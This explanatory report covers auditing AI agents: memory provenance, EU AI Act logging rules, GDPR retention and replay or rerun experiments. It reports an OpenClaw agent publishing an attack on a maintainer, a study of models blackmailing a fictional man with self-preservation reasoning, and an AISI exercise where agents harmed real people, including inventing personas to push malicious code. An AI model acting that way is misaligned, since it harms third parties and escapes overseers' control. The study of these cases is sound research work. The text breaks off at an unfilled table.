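The reviewer might have only the June transcript, which includes the messages, tool calls and tool results but not the memory that the software added. It shows B's request, the order lookup and the escalation. A random draw, an outdated policy or a stored entry could each explain the escalation, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the transcript which is more likely.

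With the full June context and the September memory store, the reviewer can see that the agent received "customer disputes charges often" and that the store now holds "two duplicate charges, both our error". The entry has changed since June, but the reviewer can't tell who changed it, whether they did so before or after B complained, or what the original wording was based on. With only the September store, the reviewer could wrongly conclude that the agent had the fair wording and escalated anyway. Even if the two texts matched, the reviewer wouldn't know where the entry came from.

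A versioned store keeps every version of an entry and records who or what wrote it, when, from which source, and which decisions later read it. For B it might contain this:

| Version and date | Writer | Source | Text | Read in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 12 March | Memory extractor, prompt 4 | B's message in the March chat | "Customer says we charged twice, in January and March" | No decision |
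| 2, 2 April | Nightly merge, prompt 2 | Version 1 and an entry from January | "Customer disputes charges often" | May delivery query, June refund request |
| 3, 20 July | Staff member 12 | Payment records | "Two duplicate charges, both our error" | No decision yet |

The reviewer works backwards from June and finds that the April merge changed the meaning. The reviewer can then follow the source to the March chat, where the payment lookup shows that B was right. Working forwards, the reviewer finds that the agent also received version 2 when B asked about a delivery in May, so the shop should check that case too. The same merge prompt, identified in the writer column, may also have distorted other customers' entries.

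Shah and Kathrotia specify what software should record to make this possible. When it writes a memory, it should record the identifiers and hashes of the source passages, the writer, a trust label and the result of any check. When it merges memories, it should also list the entries that the new one replaces or revokes. When it assembles a context, it should record hashes of the memories it included. They want the code around the model to write these records, because a model's output may misstate what was in its context.

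They add that the operator must keep a conversation for as long as any memory drawn from it exists. If the shop deletes chats after 90 days, it will delete the March chat around 10 June but keep using the entry based on it. The entry's link to its source then no longer works, and the reviewer cannot learn from the chat that B was right. Keeping chats and old versions for longer can conflict with a customer's right to have data deleted.

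Trust labels are hard to preserve when memory entries are merged. If the merged entry takes the lowest trust level of any of its sources, one unreliable source makes the whole entry untrusted. Zhan and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, and the rates of forbidden and permitted actions both fell to 5.1 per cent, so the rule mostly stopped agents from using memory. Shah and Kathrotia suggest tracking the source of each claim, or summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

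They tested their scheme on 240 runs with planted faults and report that it caught violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed. Because they designed the records and ran the test on planted faults, the result is weaker evidence about unforeseen faults.

### What research on auditing memory covers

Ding and colleagues' survey covers 435 works. They began with 97 and added the rest in fifteen rounds of searching, mainly for work published between 2023 and June 2026. They labelled each work with the life-cycle stages it deals with, and a work could have several labels. Of the 435 works, 269 deal with retrieval, 200 with writing, 88 with audit, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback.

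About one work in five therefore deals with audit in some way. That share is probably too high for the field as a whole, because many search rounds targeted work on permissions, deletion and recovery. The labels are also approximate. A second person independently labelled 236 of the works and agreed on 82 per cent of the stage labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58.

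The counts support the claim that researchers neglect rollback better than the claim that they neglect audit, which has more works than the observation stage (68). The stronger criticism of audit research in Ding and colleagues' survey is that most provenance work records where information came from, but few systems maintain those links in a form that someone can search and use to correct or delete derived entries.

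They also argue that an audit depends on what the software recorded earlier. To connect the June escalation to the March chat, a reviewer needs the entry's sources and a link from the decision to the entry, and the software has to save both as it works. Without them, an audit "can only inspect the current value of state ...".

This is right about the memory store, but a reviewer who also has B's old chats could search them for remarks about charges and find the March conversation as a likely source. This would still be a guess, and if B had mentioned charges in six chats, the reviewer couldn't tell which of them the merge had used.

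A small pilot in the survey shows how easily this information is lost. Ding and colleagues tested seven memory set-ups in nine scenarios, which included deletion requests, withdrawn permissions and malicious instructions. The test contained 15 obligations, such as recording a deletion or reporting which permission was in force. Three set-ups that worked from the raw text met 7 of the 15. Two that extracted facts from the text met only 4 and 3, because extraction dropped the fields on permissions, deletion and trust. These five set-ups all used the same small language model, and the survey presents the results as an illustration, not a test of commercial products.

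Customers may not know that an assistant has stored memories about them. In a study cited by the survey, Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 real entries from ChatGPT's memory and found that the system had created 96 per cent of them without the user's authorisation. Ding and colleagues also read the public documentation of several assistants. They found that users can often view and delete memories, but that the documentation rarely describes a way to see what a derived memory was based on. The companies may keep internal logs that the public documentation doesn't mention.

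### Why presence in the context does not prove cause

Ding and colleagues define an audit as reconstructing which records "justified" an action. Software can log which entries it gave the model, but it can't directly log which of them justified the action, because the model computes its output from the whole context. If B's context had twelve entries, the log would link all twelve to the escalation, even one about B's preferred delivery time.

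Provenance is better at ruling out an entry's influence than at proving it, because an entry that never reached the context cannot have influenced the model directly. The reviewer has to check the context itself, because software may retrieve ten entries and then drop five to save space. An entry can also influence the model indirectly through a summary made from it, which is another reason to record lineage.

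A reviewer cannot tell whether an entry like B's affects the agent's decisions just by collecting more read records. Suppose the agent escalates 30 per cent of requests from customers with such an entry and 10 per cent of the others. Customers with such entries have had more billing problems, so their requests may need staff more often.

When Zhan and colleagues switched memory off, no model took the action, because the later request left out a value that only the memory supplied. B's agent, however, could have escalated without any memory, so the shop would have to run the June request repeatedly with and without the entry to measure the entry's effect.

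### An instruction file without a history

In February 2026, a dispute among programmers raised the question of who had written an agent's instructions. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which appeared to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, had proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the proposal. A reply from the account linked to a blog post attacking him, Willison (2026) reported on 12 February. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

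Shambaugh reproduced the operator's statement and the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file included an instruction to have strong opinions and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It also described the agent's files as its memory between sessions and ended with an invitation to edit: "This file is yours to evolve." The agent was supposed to tell the user about any change. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and did not know when two headings, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or changed.

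Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that no agent was involved. He did not divide the 75 per cent by whether the operator had made the file combative or the agent had done so through its own edits, but he thought a mixture of the two was most likely.

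Without a version history, Shambaugh had to judge authorship by style. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggested a person, while other lines resembled a model's writing. This is weak evidence, since a person can paste in text that a model wrote. He also linked to a comparison with OpenClaw's default file, which shows how the two texts differ but not when each difference arose or who introduced it.

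Shambaugh acknowledged that the anonymous operator might have made the file up. The agent's blog had a matching copy without the last several lines, but the operator could upload to that blog too. Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company had a full record.

A version history outside the agent's control would have dated every change and, if the agent and the operator used separate accounts, identified who made it. Someone would still have had to run the agent with and without the line "Don't stand down" to learn whether it contributed to the attack.

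## Legal duties to keep logs, and limits on keeping them

A reviewer can use a version history or a saved context only if it still exists when someone complains. In the European Union, the AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how much personal data any organisation may keep and for how long. Both laws are relevant to a record like customer B's.

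### Which systems the logging duty covers

The AI Act's logging duty applies only to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these include AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI with sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement (Annex III).

The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk. Annex III doesn't list refunds, and under draft Commission guidelines summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system whose purpose isn't listed there cannot be high-risk under that annex. Since 2 August 2026, the shop has had to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, but the Act doesn't require it to log what the agent does. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) has the heading "Your agent is probably high-risk", which fits the article's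 own examples, such as credit applications and emergency calls, but not agents in general.

The agent would become high-risk if the shop let customers pay in instalments and used it to assess their creditworthiness. Sending doubtful cases to staff would not change that, because classification under the draft guidelines depends on a system's purpose, not on whether a human is involved. The guidelines also treat linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If a separate credit agent used the refund agent's notes, such as "customer disputes charges often", the refund agent could therefore become part of a high-risk system.

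To see what the Act would then require, suppose both customers apply in June to pay in instalments. The agent reads the note about B, accepts A's application and refuses B's.

### Would the log have to contain B's context?

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the recorded events must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after release and help the deployer monitor its operation. The provider develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. A shop that builds and uses its own agent is both.

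The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. These logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even these logs may lack the data a reviewer needs to compare similar cases. If a camera takes two similar pictures of one person and only one produces a match, the log need not contain the picture that didn't match.

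B's credit decision falls under the general text, which does not mention prompts, retrieved documents, memory or even the model version, so the case for logging the note depends on the three purposes. A note that unfairly lowers customers' chances of credit is a risk that the provider should be able to find, and it could not do so from a log of refusals alone. This is a good reason to record that the agent read the note and that a nightly merge wrote it. It is a weaker reason to store the full context of every call, because identifiers and digests might be enough as long as the texts exist elsewhere.

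A draft European standard supports this narrower reading. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Both credit decisions could pass this test, since the agent ran the approved version and did the job it was built for each time, but B would still not know why A got the instalment plan.

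The draft defines an event more broadly, as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. The April merge that rewrote B's note would count, as would an approval that never arrived. However, the provider decides which events to log partly by assessing possible harms, and the draft limits harm to injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. A discriminatory refusal of credit could qualify, but a late £80 refund is unlikely to.

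Therefore, a log could probably satisfy Article 12 without including B's full context or the text of the note. A provider would find it harder to justify a log that recorded nothing about the agent's use of memory.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper hosted by the machine-learning conference ICML, interprets Article 12 more strictly. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy it when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, an employee might confirm B's refusal without opening the payment records. Such failures are a good reason to log what staff saw and did, but the paper's reading of the law is less convincing, because Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify human reviewers only for biometric systems.

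Article 12 also doesn't explicitly require tamper-proof logs. The Help Net Security article recommends signing every entry with a key that the agent doesn't hold, and its author is building a product that does this. A reviewer can still check an unsigned log against the payment service's records, so the article overstates its case when it says a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it undetected.

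### How long the logs must last

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control.

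Six months can be too short for a system with memory. If the shop deletes log entries after exactly six months, it loses the record of how B's March remark became a memory on 12 September, and the record of the April merge on 2 October. But the note can influence decisions for years if nobody corrects it. A provider could reasonably conclude that the suitable period for log entries about memory is longer than the minimum. Where a possible harm is irreversible, the CEN draft would also extend retention until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

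Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under an organisation's control, so they may not cover the language model supplier's records of which server and software version answered B. The supplier is not normally the provider of the high-risk system that the shop builds on its model, and the Act gives it separate obligations.

### Systems that keep learning

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. B's memory could create such a loop if the agent refuses credit, the software stores "credit refused", and the agent then treats that entry as a reason to refuse again. The article may not cover this case, since the Act leaves open whether stored memory counts as learning. A cautious provider would assume that it does, because the effect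 on B is the same either way.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or modifies its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

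Suppose the shop's documentation states that the agent stores facts about customers and merges them every night. This describes how the agent will change, but not how the changes will affect its decisions. The exemption refers to performance as well as to the system, so the more natural reading is that the provider must also set limits on performance, such as a maximum error rate on a fixed set of test applications. A log of memory writes would then show whether the agent changed as planned, and repeated tests would show whether its performance stayed within the limits.

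The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the modifications, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

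For example, a company whose software detects fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The protocol would specify the training images, a separate set of test images, and the share of fractures that the new version must find. Under the plan, the company could not release a version that fell below this threshold. A version that also detected tumours would normally need a new submission.

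The guidance also recommends that manufacturers state whether updates will be automatic, and whether they will be the same on every device or vary with local conditions. The second point is relevant to memory, since B's note changes the agent only for B. A regulator could not approve each note in advance, but it could approve the rules for writing notes and a set of tests on customers with different histories. Such a plan would give the reviewer a dated statement of how the agent was supposed to change, to compare with the log of how it did, though it would not explain B's refusal.

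### Current dates and unfinished standards

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 12 will apply to systems under Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to those under Annex I from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The National Law Review guide, written after the Omnibus took effect, describes the core requirements as unchanged.

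Systems already on the market have a grace period, and the Omnibus clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the Act as first adopted, the high-risk rules applied to most of these systems only after their design changed significantly. A provider that relies on this exception will need a dated history of the system's configuration to show that no such change occurred.

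ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is nearly complete. Voting on a draft ran from November 2025 to February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final-draft stage, and that neither it nor CEN's logging standard was finished. The German standards body DIN lists "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page for *Artificial intelligence*, alongside a final draft of the European version, but the year does not establish that the international standard has been published.

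The European catalogue lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for CEN's standard and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave providers of Annex III systems about six months to adapt. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went to the vote, acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, summarises the information the draft requires, including errors, retries, fallbacks and escalations, with timestamps and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The emphasis on errors does not suit B's case well, because an agent that refuses credit based on a misleading note produces no error message.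 The summary does not mention memory.

### When data protection law limits the record

The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data in certain circumstances. The exceptions include data the organisation has a legal duty to keep or needs to establish or defend a legal claim.

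The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that must be kept under a legal duty. If B asks for erasure in July, the shop can probably keep the entries that Article 12 requires until December. It has a weaker case for keeping the full context, because Article 12 is vague and doesn't clearly require it. The original refund agent is not high-risk, so the logging duty doesn't apply to it, and the shop would need another reason to keep the data, such as the need to answer B's complaint.

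Some technical choices reduce the conflict. The shop can replace B's name with a random code and keep the key separately, so that a reviewer can still connect the March chat, the April merge and the June decision. Removing every identifier would break that connection. When the retention period ends, the shop can delete the text and any random value it added before hashing, leaving only the digest in the chain. A data protection authority might still regard the digest as personal data.

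The shop also cannot count on its model supplier to keep a copy. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy was to delete most API inputs and outputs after 30 days, and some business customers had agreements that it would store none. A shop that relied on such a copy could lose B's context about five months before the AI Act's minimum retention period ended.

### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

A US copyright case raised the same conflict. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats deleted by users, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

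On 9 October 2025, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved, and to preserve data from certain accounts the news organisations had flagged. The parties then disagreed about a sample of 20 million conversations, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026.

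OpenAI argued on privacy grounds that the orders affected many people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had relied on its promise to delete their chats. Those chats can contain medical, financial or legal details, which may identify a person even without a name. Storing chats for longer also increases the amount of data that could be stolen.

The news organisations argued that deleted chats might contain unrecoverable evidence of copying. They also suggested that users who asked ChatGPT for paywalled articles might be especially likely to delete their chats. If so, the surviving logs would understate how often copying occurred. Suppose 20 in 1,000 chats reproduce an article, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the others. The remaining logs would contain 10 such chats out of 892, or 1.1 per cent, compared with a true rate of 2 per cent.

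This is a sound reason to preserve some chats before users delete them, but not necessarily all of them. A random sample taken as the chats occurred would avoid the same bias and affect far fewer people, though it would have to be large if copying is rare. OpenAI claimed that 99.99 per cent of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case. At that rate, the 20 million would include about 2,000 relevant conversations, and a random sample of 100,000 would include about 10. The figure supports OpenAI's privacy argument, but it also helps explain why the other side wanted so many conversations.

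A random sample without names would be of little use to B, who needs an explanation of one particular decision. The shop cannot know which customers will complain, so it has to keep everyone's full context for at least a short time. It could delete most contexts after, say, 90 days, suspend deletion for anyone who complains, and keep the sources of a stored note for as long as the agent can read the note.

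## Repeating the same interaction: replay and rerun experiments

While the shop still has customer B's June context, it can run the refund request again in two ways. For a replay, it uses the recorded inputs and settings, including the seed if it has one, and checks whether the agent escalates the case in the same words. For reruns, it starts from the same recorded point many times, letting the decoder draw new random numbers each time, to find out how often the agent escalates. Either way, the agent should receive recorded tool results and have no access to the live payment service, because otherwise every run that ended in a refund would pay B another £80.

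Replay looks easiest at temperature zero, where greedy decoding needs no seed. Even then, the same request can produce different answers.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Computers store most fractional numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In a system that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 equals 100, because each step rounds 100.4 down to 100. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) equals 101, because 100.8 rounds up. A token's score depends on a very large number of such additions. Doing them in a different order can change the score slightly, which can be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

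Researchers disagree about what changes the order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changes to how GPUs, the chips that language models mostly run on, schedule the many calculations they do at once. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects that explanation. It points out that a GPU repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time. Calculating token scores normally involves no step whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

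The post attributes the variation to batch size. A server processes several customers' requests together because this is faster. When the batch is large, each GPU core can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the parts, which changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the probabilities for B's request could depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, although no information passes from their requests to B's.

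The two explanations have different consequences for a reviewer because the timing of thousands of parallel calculations would be nearly impossible to log, while the server's operator could record batch size. The operator could also record how the server divided a long context into pieces, which also affects the order of calculations. A shop that rents its model from a provider can't see either detail.

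### How much the answers differ

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

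Both statements are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The count of 80 measures differences in wording, which matter to a reviewer only if they change the facts stated or the action taken. For an agent like the shop's, it would be more useful to count how many of the 1,000 runs ended in a refund.

The company then replaced the numerical routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60 per cent longer than the standard software, although according to the post, much of the slowdown came from code nobody had yet optimised.

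Yuan and colleagues, in a paper also published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested what happens when the hardware changes too. They ran four small models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the tests in three number formats: BF16, a common 16-bit format that stores only 7 bits of a number's significant digits; FP16, which stores 10; and FP32, which stores 23.

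The least stable result came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long reasoning traces, on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. A standard deviation that large means the best and worst results were at least 17 points apart, so the abstract's phrase "up to 9% variation" understates the spread. In FP32, the accuracy did not change.

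On a test of only 30 problems, one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. Yuan and colleagues also recorded the position of the first token at which two answers to the same problem differed. In BF16, more than 90 per cent of the 500 problems produced a difference somewhere, compared with only 2.2 per cent in FP32. Many of the BF16 differences probably had no effect on the final answer. Some of the others would have cancelled out, with one problem going from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, so a steady average can hide changes that matter to the people who receive the answers.

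FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. The group therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and results differed on fewer than 3.4 per cent of problems. The group did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters.

### Which tokens are most likely to change

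Numerical noise also shifts the probabilities from which a sampling decoder draws. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, each run on four types of GPU. They used ten exam questions and filled the rest of each batch with other questions. They repeated each set-up 50 times and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every position until any two runs chose different tokens.

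About 90 per cent of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent over the 50 runs, and roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. But most of the probabilities were close to zero and hardly varied. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains why. With only two possible tokens, the probability *p* of the first depends on the difference *d* between their scores:

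p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A small error in *d* changes *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times the error. An error of 0.1 raises *p* by about 2.5 percentage points when *p* is 0.5, but by only 0.1 points when *p* is 0.99. For any model or GPU, noise in the scores therefore matters mainly where the model has two or more serious candidates.

In the toy refund example at temperature 1, the agent looks up the order if the random draw is below 0.637 and escalates if it is just above. If noise moves that boundary by one percentage point, the same seed leads to a different action only when the draw falls between the old and new boundaries, which happens once in 100 runs. A long reasoning trace contains many such choices. If 200 tokens each have a 1 per cent chance of changing, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. So a recorded seed may often reproduce a short decision but rarely a long trace,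 unless the operator also controls the numerical routines.

Fu and colleagues suggest that an operator could estimate how sensitive an answer is from the token probabilities of a single run. If the shop had logged those probabilities for B, a reviewer could see whether the escalation was a near-tie. The method is less useful for predicting how server load affects an answer, because the evidence on that conflicts. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. The two groups used different hardware arrangements and batch sizes, and an operator can't tell from either result which batch size is safe for a replay.

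A better approach is to measure the noise floor, which is how much runs differ when nobody has deliberately changed anything. The shop can replay B's request at several levels of server load and count how often the action changes.

### What a replay proves and what reruns estimate

Suppose the shop runs its own model with deterministic routines, replays B's request with the recorded seed, and gets the recorded escalation word for word. The recorded context, configuration and seed are then enough to reproduce the output. This is a good check that the record of one model call is complete, because the replay would probably have produced different text if the software had left the stored note out of the log.

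A successful replay doesn't prove the record is genuine. A shop that wanted to hide the note could delete it from B's context, rerun the agent with different seeds until it escalated anyway, and log that run as the original. The false record would replay perfectly, but it wouldn't match a digest that the shop had given to an outside party in June.

A replay that doesn't reproduce the recorded output is harder to interpret. The log may lack something that was in the context, the provider may have updated the model, or the server may have added the same numbers in a different order. Ten replays that agree with one another but not with the record don't identify the cause, because all ten may have run on a quiet test server while the original ran on a busy one.

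Unlike replays, reruns do not have to match the original token for token. If the agent escalates in 30 of 100 reruns, its chance of escalating from B's context is probably near 30 per cent. Numerical noise matters less than in a replay, as long as it raises the probability about as often as it lowers it. Yuan and colleagues' results with random sampling are consistent with this. In BF16, the differences in average accuracy between configurations shrank for all four models when the group increased the runs per competition problem from 16 to 64.

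In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing a model to give identical outputs hides information an evaluator needs. A language model defines a range of possible answers, and a test that samples only one can miss rare but dangerous behaviour. They report that single deterministic runs underestimated both what models could do and how often the models failed when someone rephrased the instructions. They would rather keep the distribution of outputs stable ("distributional reproducibility") or the meaning of the answers stable ("semantic stability") than make every run bit-for-bit identical.

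The toy refund example supports their point about testing. A test with greedy decoding would find no escalations, although the agent escalates in 20 per cent of cases at temperature 1. A test of a live system that samples therefore has to sample too.

This objection applies much more to greedy testing than to deterministic numerical routines. Joshi and colleagues include the absence of sampling in their definition of bitwise determinism, but a sampled output is also repeatable if the seed and the probabilities are fixed. With Thinking Machines Lab's routines, the shop could run B's request with 1,000 different seeds to see the range of outcomes, then repeat any one of those runs exactly. Joshi and colleagues themselves call bitwise determinism "extremely valuable" for debugging and for some scientific audits. The remaining dispute is mostly about the extra computing time. A shop that only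 wants to know how often its agent escalates has little reason to use slower routines.

### Resampling from a point inside a transcript

A reviewer can start reruns partway through an interaction by cutting off the transcript at a chosen point and having the model continue from there many times. Comparing the results from several starting points shows where an outcome became likely. The figures below for B's case are invented.

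| Last sentence the reviewer keeps | Escalations in 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| None, only the context | 30 |
| "The order arrived on Monday, within the return period." | 27 |
| "This customer disputes charges often." | 71 |
| "A member of staff should check this one." | 98 |

Chance could easily explain the fall from 30 to 27, but not the rise to 71. The escalation became likely when the model wrote the sentence about disputed charges. The reviewer still wouldn't know whether the model would have escalated anyway if it had not written that sentence.

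Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a way to test this. For each sentence in a reasoning trace, they kept the text before it and generated new continuations. They then compared the outcomes of continuations that replaced the sentence with something different in meaning and the outcomes with the original sentence in place. If *P*(*k*) is the share of runs ending in outcome *k* without the sentence and *Q*(*k*) the share with it, the effect of the sentence is

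D = Σ P(k) log(P(k) / Q(k))

where the sum runs over all outcomes. *D* is zero when the sentence makes no difference and grows as the two sets of outcomes move apart.

A model often comes back to a removed idea later in the trace. If the reviewer removes "This customer disputes charges often" and the model writes "there is a history of billing complaints" two sentences later, the comparison will make the idea look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling whenever the idea returned. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed to get rid of its idea, and they measured the sentence's effect only in traces where the idea never came back.

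They applied this to a fictional scenario from earlier research in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which appeared in some traces, were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four interventions, and their effect was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With just two outcomes at roughly even odds, an effect of that size would mean a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as sending the man an email, had larger effects.

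Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival look more like justifications after the fact than causes of the blackmail. The experiment supports this for the written sentences. But removing a sentence removes only the words, so something like a preference for survival could still have influenced the model without appearing in the text. The experiment also started only from traces that ended in blackmail, so the results describe how those traces came about and don't measure how often blackmail occurs.

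Editing a trace by hand takes less computation than resampling, but it can give misleading results. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into traces. Those written by people or taken from other traces changed the final outcome very little, while those the model had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The immediate effects were closer. In the blackmail scenario, 64.7 per cent of the handwritten sentences and 67.4 per cent of the resampled ones changed the model's next steps. The models seem to have returned to their original course more often after a sentence they would not have written.

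Another experiment by the group shows that a reviewer's choice of where to cut a transcript can affect the result. The group gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of the trace, and had the model finish it. The more of the old trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. In B's case, removing the note from the context but keeping half of the reasoning that followed it would leave much of the note's influence in place. To test the note itself, as in a matched comparison, the shop has to start the rerun from a point before the model has written anything.

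### How many runs a rare event requires

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code.

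If *x* of *n* runs contain an event, the observed rate is *r* = *x*/*n*. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If someone repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true rate, provided the runs were independent. For the 30 escalations in 100 reruns of B's request, the interval is 22 to 40 per cent.

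Across AISI's 122 runs, the rate is 10/122, or 8.2 per cent, with an interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. At a true rate of 8.2 per cent, the chance that ten new runs would all be clean is

(1 − 0.082)^10 ≈ 0.43

An evaluator who ran the exercise ten times and saw nothing wrong would therefore have learned little. The evaluator would need about 35 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

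The pooled rate is useful only as an illustration, because it mixes models that behaved very differently. AISI gives the number of runs for two of them, and subtracting those from the total gives the rest.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval | Chance that ten new runs are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
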